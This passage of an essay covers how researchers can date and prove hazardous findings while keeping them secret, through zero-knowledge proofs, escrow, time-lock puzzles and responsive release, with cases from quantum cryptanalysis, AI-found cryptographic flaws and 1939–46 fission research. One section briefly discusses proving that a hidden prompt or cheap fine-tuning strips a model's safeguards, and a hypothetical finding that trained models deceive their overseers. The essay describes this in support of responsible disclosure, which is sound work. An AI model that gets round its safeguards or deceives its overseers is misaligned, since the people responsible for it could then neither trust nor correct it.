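This protects Alice from Bob, but it is a problem if she wants priority. Bob could have faked the record, so it won't convince anybody else, and she has only his word that she passed. A technique named after the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir solves this. Alice prepares all the rounds at once, using hashes instead of boxes, and computes the coin tosses from another hash of everything she has locked. She can't know the tosses until she has locked everything, and anyone can check them later. She could keep reshuffling until she got tosses she liked, so 20 rounds would no longer be enough. With 128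 rounds, she would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to cheat.

Blum extended his method to any theorem with a proof written in formal logic. Bob learns that a proof exists, that it is no longer than a stated limit, and that Alice knows it. One of Blum's examples was Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved. If Kuperberg really had a short proof and had formalised it, he could have shown that it was correct and short.

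Like a hash, though, the test could not have shown that the work was his own. According to Scientific American's *The most unhelpful possible way to prove something*, this method also conceals the understanding that a proof conveys, which is the real reward for mathematicians. With a hazardous finding, however, concealing that understanding is the purpose.

### Google's hidden circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and much of the traffic on the web. Each user has a private key and a matching public key, and an ordinary computer would take far too long to work out the private key from the public one. A large quantum computer could do it quickly, using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one large enough. The size needed depends partly on how efficient a circuit researchers can design. A circuit here is a list of basic operations, more like a program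 than a piece of hardware.

On 31 March 2026, Google Quantum AI and its co-authors announced that they had much more efficient circuits for this attack and would not publish them. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) gave the resources required in two units, logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made from hundreds of physical qubits, so the number of logical qubits indicates how big the machine must be. A Toffoli gate is an operation that flips one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates are resource-intensive, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes.

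One circuit needed fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needed fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The company estimated that a machine with under 500,000 physical qubits could run them in a few minutes. Earlier estimates of the physical qubits required were about twenty times higher.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, explain why they published an estimate of the resources an attack would need but withheld the circuits. Replacing a currency's cryptography is slow, and people who overestimate those resources may put it off. Publishing the circuits could help an attacker. But an estimate without evidence would look unscientific, and a false alarm can itself harm a currency, whose value depends on confidence. So they wanted to give defenders an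 estimate that anyone could check.

Most of the work in the attack consists of adding points on an elliptic curve, an operation that combines two points to give a third. The proof covers a single addition. One version of the hidden circuit uses at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses at most 1,425 and 2.1 million. The whole attack takes 28 additions, each with 3 × 2¹⁶ extra gates for looking up values in tables. With the first version, this comes to

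28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 65,536) ≈ 81 million

Toffoli gates, which is within the 90 million that Google announced.

To prove the claim about one addition, the team wrote a public program that simulates a circuit on an ordinary computer, tests its answers and counts its gates and qubits. They then used a tool that proves a program ran correctly on a secret input. Trail of Bits, a security company that later attacked the proof, gives a simple example in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. Suppose a program adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. The proof shows that the program produced 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case, the secret input was the circuit, and the program output the circuit's hash and size limits.

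The program tested each circuit on 9,024 pairs of points, and the circuit had to get every one right. The program derived the test points from the circuit itself, much as Alice derives her coin tosses, so the team couldn't pick easy ones. If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1 percent of inputs, its chance of passing would be less than

(1 − 0.01)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

This doesn't rule out rarer errors. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest with the same style of test, in which entrants kept making harmless changes to a circuit until they got a set of test points that it could pass. A circuit that is wrong for one input in a thousand would pass about once in 8,300 tries. Shor's method tolerates a few errors, so this hardly weakens Google's claim, but it would matter a great deal for a result that had to work every time.

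### The forged proof

In mid-April Trail of Bits published a proof of its own. It appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits, less than half as many operations as Google's, and no Toffoli gates. The company had found and exploited flaws in the checking program rather than making a breakthrough in quantum computing. It had prepared a file that hid its resource-intensive operations from the gate counter and took shortcuts that wouldn't work on a real quantum computer. The proof passed Google's original verification, and no cryptographic test could have distinguished it from proof of a real improvement.

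Google repaired the program, and the company's scientific claims stood. But for two weeks, anyone who relied on the proof had in effect been relying on Google's honesty. An expert would have been suspicious of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, but Trail of Bits could have made the program report a more plausible number. The flaw was in the program, which accepted files it should have rejected. The cryptography correctly proved that the program had accepted them. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers, rather than eliminating it.

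Trail of Bits says it could find the flaws only because Google had published the program with thorough instructions. A researcher who hides a result should therefore make the checking program as open as possible and expect the first version to have mistakes.

Google's proof relies on elliptic curves for its own security, so a quantum computer that could carry out the attack could also forge the proof. Once such computers exist, the proof will be good evidence only if people can show that it was made before then.

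### Two months of secrecy

On 1 June the French researcher Schrottenloher published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), with code to build and test the circuits. They need slightly more qubits than Google's and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. He declined to discuss Google's reasons for secrecy at length, and said only that he was following earlier work, which aimed to make results fully reproducible.

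The part of adding two points that takes the most computation is a division, which designers usually base on Euclid's method for finding common divisors. The method repeatedly subtracts and halves one pair of numbers, while a second pair keeps track of the answer. Earlier circuits updated both pairs together. Schrottenloher's circuit processes the first pair alone, keeps a compact record of the choice at each step, and then replays the record on the second pair. This saves memory and also performs a multiplication without extra computation. He took the idea from a paper on a different quantum algorithm that Google's own researchers released in October 2025.

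In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, written the same day, Craig Gidney (2026) said that he and his co-authors had expected this. They knew that anyone who read their earlier papers could work out the secret, and they hadn't expected it to last the year. Gidney had found the improvement about a year earlier and had meant to publish it as usual. When others questioned whether that was wise, he accepted the zero-knowledge proof as a compromise, partly because he had always wanted to publish one. He now thinks "We should just publish openly."

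One of his three reasons is that announcing a secret attracts competitors. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He calls the contest that Long and colleagues describe a direct consequence of the Google paper. It opened in late May, and more than a hundred people entered, working with AI agents. By 26 July their best circuit had cut the product of qubits and Toffoli gates to less than half of Google's figure, although it performed a somewhat easier task. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the contest report and the paper that withheld the circuits.

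| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Gidney also argues that knowing a solution exists can be enough to help someone find it. He mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Within days of the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already written in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that he suspected other groups would soon find a smaller circuit, now that they knew there was one. He had never seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this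 way. A reader of his blog recalled that in 2017 somebody announced an attack on a conventional cryptographic system without the details, and somebody else worked them out within a week.

The remaining objection is that criminals and governments can learn from a proof whom to coerce. Gidney writes that if quantum computers already existed, it would be idiotic to publish a proof that you alone knew how to drastically reduce the resources that attacks need. A zero-knowledge proof puts its author at more risk than a boast does, because it shows that the author isn't bluffing. A private timestamp avoids this danger but gives defenders no warning.

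Schrottenloher's success is weaker evidence for the first two objections than it may seem. The main idea was already in print, so his paper mostly shows how hard it is to keep a result secret after publishing the ideas behind it. A discovery without such earlier publications might have stayed secret longer. Still, Google's announcement gave him exact figures to aim for, and he presents his paper as a response to it.

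Both objections apply to any announcement that people believe, with or without a proof. But defenders need to believe it too, and a proof that persuades a currency's developers to hurry will also persuade rivals that the problem is worth their time.

It is hard to tell how much the proof added for defenders, because at least some experts also judged the claim by its authors and its plausibility. Simon (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, told a forum of cryptographers that he usually doubted claims that left out details, but that this paper had some very well reputed names on it. Another member called the proof arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. A third found the numbers unsurprising because researchers had published a comparable result for another cryptographic system the year before.

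Gidney calls the benefits of the proof negligible, and in this case he seems to be right. Google plans to finish replacing its own vulnerable cryptography in 2029, so a secret that lasts two months makes little difference. The paper's argument would be stronger for a flaw that defenders could fix in weeks. Trail of Bits warns that even then, defenders benefit from eventually seeing the technical details, which a proof can't replace.

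### Who got the credit

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on "being the first to match our circuits", which publicly credited his speed while keeping priority for Google. Schrottenloher did not contest this. He describes the Google result as the earlier one and compares his own circuits with it. With only a hash, Google would have had to open its files in June to show that it had such circuits in March, but its proof let it keep them closed.

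The proof secured priority for showing that the attack could need so few computing resources, but credit for the method came from elsewhere. Long and colleagues attribute its central idea, recording and replaying the steps, to the paper that Google's researchers published openly in October 2025, and credit Schrottenloher with the construction they built on. They use the withheld circuits as a benchmark to beat, and adopt the testing procedure that came with them.

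Schrottenloher also devised some arithmetic shortcuts that, as far as he knows, nobody had described before. Google may have had the same ones in March, but the proof can't confirm this because it reveals nothing about how the circuits work. Google could settle the question by releasing the circuit files, which readers could then compare with the published hashes. There are two sets of hashes because the team changed how it computed them in April. The team says the circuits stayed the same, but readers can't check this until it releases the files.

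### Which AI findings could use such a proof?

A zero-knowledge proof requires a public test that a computer can run on the hidden result. Google had such a test, because anyone can check whether a circuit has added two points correctly, but an AI researcher with a hazardous finding may not have one.

This approach works best for formal mathematics. Suppose a researcher's AI model finds a fast way to break a widely used cipher, along with a formal proof that the method works. Proof checkers already verify such proofs automatically, so the researcher could run one with her proof as the secret input. Readers would learn that the cipher is weak without learning why.

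Software flaws also suit this kind of proof. The hidden result might be an input that makes a particular version of a program crash or reveal a password. Babbush and colleagues note that cryptographers had already tested such proofs on publicly known vulnerabilities. Anthropic conceded that its 15 hashed files could have been empty, and such a proof could have ruled that out for at least some of them.

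It is harder to prove that a hidden prompt gets around a model's safeguards. If the model's weights are public, the checking program could run the model on the prompt and score the answer. But proving every step of a computation takes far more computing power than running it, and large models already need a lot. The scoring program would also have to distinguish a dangerous answer from confident nonsense. A researcher could find a prompt that fools the scorer, much as Trail of Bits fooled Google's gate counter, and might do so without meaning to. If the model is closed, she doesn't have the weights and would need the company's help.

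The amount of computation is a serious obstacle to proving that a training method works. The Google proof covered several billion steps of an ordinary processor. Training a large model can take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is over a million billion times as many. A method that strips a model's safeguards with a little extra training would need much less computation, so it might become provable sooner. The researcher could instead prove that she has a finished model that scores well on some test, but that wouldn't show how she made it or that she kept the test answers out of its training.

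Broad claims about behaviour are the least suitable for this kind of proof. Suppose a researcher finds that models trained in a certain way tend to deceive the people who oversee them. No program can decide whether this is true in general. She could prove that one model gave certain answers to 50 hidden prompts, but readers would have to trust that the prompts measured deception and that she hadn't chosen them from 5,000 others that showed nothing.

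Even when a proof is feasible, she must publish the statement it proves, which can help attackers. Google's statement was a resource estimate that defenders could use. "A prompt of under 40 words makes this model explain how to produce a nerve agent" is also useful to defenders, but attackers would learn from it that a search will succeed and roughly where to look. If she left out the length or the name of the model, attackers would learn less, but so would the people who might fix the problem or give her credit.

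### Checking by trusted reviewers

The alternative is to show the whole finding to a few reviewers who promise to keep it secret. Unlike a program, they can ask for failed experiments, try their own prompts, rerun part of the training, and judge whether the result is new and important. Wood had to visit Blondlot's laboratory to show that N-rays didn't exist. A zero-knowledge proof about Blondlot's data would have shown only that he had recorded the readings he reported.

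But sharing a finding with reviewers brings back the risk of theft and leaks that anagrams were meant to reduce, and the reviewers might also reveal it under pressure. Outsiders have to trust the reviewers' word, and may discount it if the author chose or paid them, as Anthropic did with its security firms.

The two approaches work well together when a computer can test the finding. Trail of Bits improved Google's proof by examining the public program, without needing to see the circuits. Reviewers of a training method or a claim about deception would have to see the finding itself, so someone would have to find experts whom both the researcher and her rivals would trust.

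## Escrow and the rules for opening a deposit

A researcher who has published only a hash decides alone whether and when to open it. If she dies or loses the file, the hash is useless. In escrow, a third party holds the report and releases it only under an agreed condition, called the opening rule. In business, a company that pays for custom software may have the developer leave the source code with an escrow agent, who hands it over if the developer goes bankrupt.

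A keeper can preserve a report for decades. The keeper can also count each author's deposits, which makes it harder for an author to seal ten guesses and reveal only the right one. But the keeper is one more party who could leak the report or release it at the wrong time. Nobody can take back a hazardous finding once it is public, so the safety of an escrow depends heavily on the rule for opening deposits.

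| What opens the deposit | Who can prevent it | Main problem if the content is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| The author asks | The author | She gains credit by opening it, so she may ask too soon |
| A date arrives | The keeper, if the rule allows a delay | The danger may last longer |
| A repair becomes available | Whoever has to make the repair | Some hazards have no repair |
| A rival publishes the finding | Whoever judges whether the findings match | The deposit may contain more than the rival's paper |
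| Someone else deposits the same finding | Whoever judges whether the deposits match | The match may never come |
| A panel decides | The panel | Its members may have interests of their own |

Real schemes often combine these rules. The French Academy opens an envelope when the author asks, but may also open it after a hundred years. Security researchers often wait for a repair before disclosing a flaw but also set a deadline, as Anthropic does for the flaws in its hash ledger. Without a deadline, a software company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it. A deadline puts pressure on the company because the company can fix the flaw. If the finding is a way to make a pathogen spread more easily, there may be nobody for a deadline to pressure.

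### Deposits that open when they match

In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed an escrow whose agent releases a deposit only after receiving a matching one. Their main example is sexual harassment. A student whose professor has harassed her may not want to complain first, because he will attack her credibility and she doesn't know whether he has harassed anyone else. She could instead leave her complaint with an agent, who would forward it only after someone else accused the same professor.

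The secrecy also makes the complaints better evidence. If a second student describes the same behaviour without knowing of the first complaint, she can't have copied it. Sealed deposits similarly protect rival researchers from suspicion of theft.

Unlike the student, researchers want to be first and fear that a rival will publish while they keep quiet. A matching escrow could still help them. Suppose two labs each find a cheap way to strip a model's safeguards, and each deposits a report. The escrow agent could tell both labs about the match without telling the public. The labs could then settle priority by their deposit dates, and neither would need to rush to publish. They would also learn that the finding is easy enough for others to make, so the secret may not last.

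This only works if the rivals use the escrow. Ayres and Unkovic warn that some deposits will become "orphaned", meaning that the agent holds them forever because no match arrives. Nebraska ran an escrow where people in lawsuits over money could deposit settlement offers. It received 252 offers before the state ended the programme in 2004, but only one case settled this way, apparently because most of the opponents never made an offer. By contrast, a dating escrow at Yale that year matched 856 couples among 773 people, who had named 5,143 "crushes" in total. An escrow for hazardous AI findings would probably need most of the leading labs to join before matches became likely.

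Ayres and Unkovic would protect people with orphaned complaints by letting them go directly to the authorities at any time. An equivalent right for hazardous findings would let a researcher publish whenever she lost patience, so the escrow could not guarantee secrecy.

### Time-lock puzzles

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, described a way to seal a message for a set time without any keeper. The author encrypts the message and hides the key behind a calculation that takes a known number of steps:

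1. Alice multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n.
2. She picks a starting number a and a number of steps t.
3. At each step, the solver squares the current number, divides by n and keeps the remainder. After t steps the result is b, which equals a raised to the power 2ᵗ, with only the remainder kept.
4. Alice adds b to the key and publishes the sum (again keeping only the remainder), along with n, a, t and the encrypted message.
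5. She destroys p and q.

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Alice can make the puzzle in a reasonable time because she knows p and q, which let her divide 2ᵗ by (p − 1)(q − 1) and use the remainder as the exponent in place of 2ᵗ.

Suppose p is 7 and q is 11, so n is 77. A solver who starts with 2 and takes six steps gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Alice can skip these steps because she knows that (7 − 1)(11 − 1) is 60. She divides 2⁶, or 64, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴, which is 16. Once she has destroyed p and q, she has to solve the puzzle like everyone else.

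The timing is hard to control. In 1999 MIT's computer science laboratory sealed a time capsule with a puzzle that Ron Rivest had designed to last 35 years. Rivest explained in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that he assumed a speed of 3,000 squarings a second, allowed for faster computers in later years, and made the puzzle require about 80 trillion squarings. At the original speed these would have taken about 850 years, so the 35-year estimate depended almost entirely on his forecast of computer speeds.

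Bernard Fabrot solved the puzzle in April 2019, after three years and three months of computation. A second team, using special hardware, finished in May after only two months, so anyone who wanted the contents early would have needed much less than 35 years. But a puzzle that nobody works on never opens. Rivest and colleagues had warned that the method might suit only puzzles lasting less than about a month. The method also relies on p and q being hard to find from n, and a large quantum computer could find them quickly.

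A time-lock puzzle would be unsafe for a hazardous finding even if its timing were perfect, because nobody can cancel it. Rivest and colleagues suggest using such puzzles to seal auction bids, which do no harm once the auction is over. A software flaw also becomes less dangerous as users install the repair. Instructions for making a nerve agent, however, will work as well in thirty years as they do today.

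A finding can also become more dangerous with time. If Szilard had sealed his 1934 patent on the chain reaction in a five-year puzzle, it would have opened in 1939, just as physicists were realising that uranium could sustain one. A human keeper told to open it that year could at least have asked whether doing so was still wise.

### Responsive release

The main proposal for AI research dates from 2023. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, call it "responsive release". It would work as follows:

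1. Researchers who make a potentially dangerous finding write it up as a paper, but by default they don't publish it.
2. They timestamp the paper and store it in a private, encrypted repository.
3. They add a short "security statement" explaining why they withheld it.
4. If another team publishes the same finding or a "sufficiently similar" one, they publish the paper and the statement.
5. If nobody has done so after a set period, they may publish anyway.

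Wasil and colleagues took the idea from Hooke's anagram about springs, although Hooke explained his anagram without waiting for a rival to publish. They also cite a more recent precedent, in which social scientists can register the plan for a trial in advance and keep parts of it hidden until they have finished collecting and analysing the data.

The proposal is meant for findings that would speed up a race between AI developers or help careless ones catch up, such as new model architectures or the Chinchilla scaling laws. DeepMind researchers published those laws in 2022, showing how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data. Delaying such findings by even a year or two could achieve much of what the researchers want, so the option to publish later makes sense.

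Opening a deposit because nobody else has published the method after several years seems backwards for a finding that could help someone make a weapon. A method that has gone unpublished for that long is probably hard to find, so releasing it would give attackers something they might not have discovered for themselves. The case for keeping the deposit sealed therefore gets stronger the longer nobody else publishes the method.

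Wasil and colleagues concede three drawbacks. One is that the researchers would not keep all the credit, because two papers that appear in quick succession will probably split the citations and press coverage. Hill and Stein found a similar split in structural biology.

They also admit that deciding whether two findings are similar enough is subjective. Suppose a rival publishes a method that strips one model's safeguards 60 percent of the time, while the sealed paper describes a related method that works 95 percent of the time on ten models. If the judges call this a match, opening the sealed paper makes a limited attack much worse. If they don't, its author gets no credit for an idea she had first. A hash tree would let her open only the part the rival has already made public, but the judges would still have to decide where to divide the paper.

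The third drawback is that the scheme could delay results that safety researchers need. Wasil and colleagues would let a team appeal by arguing that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks. A review board drawn from the lab's own safety and security staff could decide the appeal. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that board members might fear retaliation for opposing a release that the lab's leaders want. The leaders could also want to keep results secret, such as evidence that their own model is dangerous. Outsiders couldn't object to the reasons in the security statement while the paper was withheld, because the lab would publish the two together.

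If every lab adopted responsive release, each would wait for another to publish first. This would help keep the result secret, but nobody would establish priority until a lab chose to publish or an outsider found the result. An agent who compared the labs' deposits, as Ayres and Unkovic suggest for complaints, could determine who was first without publication.

### The HAWK disclosure

AI companies already delay some publications, but usually for much less time. In June 2026 Anthropic told the designers of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better way to attack the scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, for signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers.

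The company published the attack on 28 July and arranged a simultaneous announcement to NIST's public mailing list. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) adds that the US government and some companies received advance copies. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, though larger versions remain impractical to break.

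This was a fairly easy case. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems, so there was nothing to repair before publication. Anthropic also published the method within two months, so it could claim credit in the ordinary way.

Some delay may be unavoidable when an AI model produces results faster than people can check them. Mythos took about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to Anthropic, two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. A sealed deposit at the start of that month would have dated the result without committing the company to publish a result that might be wrong.

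Anthropic ended by asking what researchers should do if a model discovered a weakness with an immediate real-world effect. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* called this question "the one that matters". Within about four months, two companies faced a version of it.

### The unpublished discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but did not name the cryptography. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

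Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. These findings are separate from the lattice cryptography work that Anthropic published on 30 November, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government.

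The statement gives no date or condition for publishing the weaknesses. An obvious rule would be to wait until people have replaced the affected cryptography. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to newer methods in the first half of 2027, but the rest of the world will take longer. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that an executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035. Replacement won't remove the danger completely. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and the newer methods can't protect those copies.

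The case also leaves priority unsettled, because without the dates outsiders can't tell which company was first, or even whether both found the same weaknesses. The companies could answer these questions later if each has a timestamped report. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) raises the possibility that the NSA knew about the weaknesses before either company, but notes that only people with access to classified information can say.

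Meanwhile, outsiders began trying to work out what the companies had found. The NSA had told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to remove several encryption methods. Soghoian reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this list that the hidden discovery might be a way to attack widely used elliptic curves with ordinary computers. This was a guess, and the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken those methods.

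More alarming guesses also spread. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described fears that much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Soghoian worries that panic will lead companies to replace their encryption too hastily and cause outages. He understands that the experts who know the details have sworn to keep them secret, and would lose access to further information if they spoke. If so, the people best able to correct false rumours can't do it. The companies could have named the affected methods and withheld the attacks. Naming the methods would have given attackers a clearer target, but keeping the names secret protects less once outsiders have narrowed down the candidates.

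The companies and the government in effect act as a panel that decides when to open the deposit. For software flaws that the government finds itself, the United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for weighing the value of keeping a flaw secret against the value of fixing it. Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Intelligence agencies use such weaknesses to spy, which gives them a reason unrelated to public safety to keep them secret. He wants people from outside those agencies to take part in the decision. Having outside members seems right for any panel that holds hazardous findings, including a lab's own review board.

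### Keeping the deposits safe

The rule for opening a deposit determines how much its keeper has to know about the contents. If a deposit opens on a date or at the author's request, the keeper can store an encrypted file without being able to read it. Someone has to read the report to judge whether it matches a rival's paper, but that reading can wait until the rival has published. The author could then give the key to two or three reviewers for that one comparison. An agent who looks for matches among the deposits, or a panel that reviews each one regularly, needs much wider access.

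Each extra reader adds risk. Wasil and colleagues imagine employees who each have a 99.5 percent chance of keeping a secret, independently of one another. They put the chance of a leak at 92 percent if 500 people know the secret. If 100 people know it, the chance is about 39 percent. They give 60 percent, but that is roughly the chance that nobody leaks it (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). For a panel of ten, the chance of a leak is about 5 percent, which is still high if the secret is how to start a pandemic.

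Wasil and colleagues think a repository could store results with "only marginal risks of leaks or espionage", though they stress that it would need protection from adversaries. This seems too optimistic for a repository that many labs share. A spy who broke into one lab would have to search its files for something useful, whereas a shared repository would hold the most dangerous findings from every lab, already written up, each with an explanation of why it was too dangerous to publish.

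Splitting the key among several keepers reduces this risk. Rivest and colleagues describe a version in which, for example, five keepers each hold one share and any three shares can rebuild the key. Two corrupt keepers can't open the deposit by themselves, and if two keepers go out of business, the other three can still open it. If each keeper had an independent 10 percent chance of leaking its share, the chance of at least three leaking would be about 0.9 percent. The risk would be higher if all five used the same software or answered to the same government.

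Rivest and colleagues suggest leaving the encrypted message somewhere public, which protects it from loss. For a hazardous report, giving copies only to the keepers would be safer, since the discoveries of December 2026 show that encryption can weaken sooner than people expect.

If a keeper closes, little is lost as long as others hold copies of the file and enough shares to reconstruct the key. The author should also keep her own copy and an independent timestamp, so that her evidence of priority doesn't depend on any keeper staying open.

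The agreement also needs to cover what happens if the author disappears. If the finding is hazardous, the keepers should leave the report sealed unless someone with authority decides to open it. Ayres and Unkovic describe a website called Just In Case I Die, which sent a customer's messages automatically unless the customer logged in to stop them. That default is sensible for the combination to a safe, but it could release a hazardous report just because the author forgot a password or was ill for a long time.

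## What credit withheld results have earned

The uranium research of 1939 to 1946 is the closest historical test of whether a dated but hidden result later brings credit. Physicists withheld findings from publication because they feared that Germany would use them to build an atomic bomb, and some of them also tried to protect the authors' priority.

### Szilard's appeal for silence

Leo Szilard learned in January 1939 that uranium nuclei could split. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep quiet about whether each split released enough neutrons for the chain reaction in his secret patent. Enrico Fermi, who was studying the question at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret*.

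Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to detect the neutrons, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. Delime (2022), in a thesis on French nuclear scientists, describes how team member Lew Kowarski went to Le Bourget airport on 8 March to send their first paper to *Nature* by air.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them until the danger had passed. The dates of receipt would show who had been first. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Columbia had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers, and Szilard's group expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.

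Joliot replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported that a group in Washington had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard explained that these neutrons were a harmless side effect and that the Washington group had agreed to cooperate. On 7 April Joliot answered that he favoured publishing.

Weart gives several reasons for Joliot's decision to publish. He believed in open, international science. He doubted everyone would keep to the agreement, and if others published, they would eclipse his team. He needed to be first to raise money for developing nuclear power. He also thought manuscripts passing between four countries would reach the Germans anyway.

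Receipt dates could have shown later that the French were first, but Joliot needed investors to know it in 1939. The plan also came from rivals, and Delime reports that Kowarski was sure they wanted to deprive the French of their lead. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

On 22 April *Nature* published the estimate by Joliot's French team that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. Publication secured the team's priority but disclosed what Szilard had wanted to keep secret. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility and helped start official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

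### Breit's committee

Scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, the splitting of nuclei, when war broke out in September 1939. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, mostly kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor and asked the journal not to print it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student of Fermi's, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

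Szilard saw that withholding results hurt a student more than it hurt him. A receipt date protects a claim to priority, but it does not help someone who needs a job next year. Szilard told the government's uranium committee that a physicist without a reputation should not have to make such a sacrifice "without being offered some compensation", and suggested a special fund to supplement salaries. The committee was almost inactive and left secrecy to the physicists.

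In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had produced a new element, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They hadn't noticed that this was the first step towards a material for bombs, but other physicists had, and protests came from as far away as Britain.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded a committee of the National Research Council to consider censorship. He then wrote to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to his subcommittee before publication. Its members read the papers, released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks he had imposed complete censorship on American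 fission research without government involvement.

Breit's scheme gave authors a date for their papers and had experts read them. If a dispute arose, these experts could confirm what the papers contained and whether the work was sound. The Academy of Sciences in Paris couldn't confirm either for a sealed envelope, nor can anyone for a hash.

### Turner's prediction and the plutonium papers

In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a short paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which doesn't split easily. Turner argued that it could absorb a neutron and change in steps into a new element that would split easily, the one later named plutonium. He suspected the idea was too speculative to do any harm, but at Szilard's urging he asked the *Physical Review* to delay the paper. Weart thinks it could have given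 the Germans an essential clue.

The Germans reached the basic idea without Turner. In July 1940 the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed in a secret report for the German army that uranium-238 could be turned into a new explosive element. Europhysics News' *French atomic reactor* (2009) reports that Kowarski and his colleague Hans von Halban, who had escaped to England in June, also raised the hope that uranium-238 might yield a new material that would split. At least three groups therefore had much the same idea within a few months, and none could read the others' work.

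Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues in Berkeley went further and made the element. In January 1941 Seaborg, McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl sent the *Physical Review* evidence that some neptunium decayed into what might be element 94. In March Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy submitted a second paper confirming that it was element 94. The journal held both papers for five years.

Nobody had set a date for printing the withheld papers. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes how John Tate, the journal's editor, took up the matter in March 1946. He had a list of 18 papers and letters whose authors had agreed to publication. Tate believed the letters revealed nothing beyond what the Smyth Report, the government's account of the bomb project, had indicated in August 1945. He consulted the president of the American Physical Society, who agreed but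 worried about "spy scare hysteria" and sent him to Richard Tolman, a former head of the project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone, but that it would be prudent to ask the army. Tate's file does not show whether he did. Many of the papers, including Turner's and the two on plutonium, appeared in the April issue.

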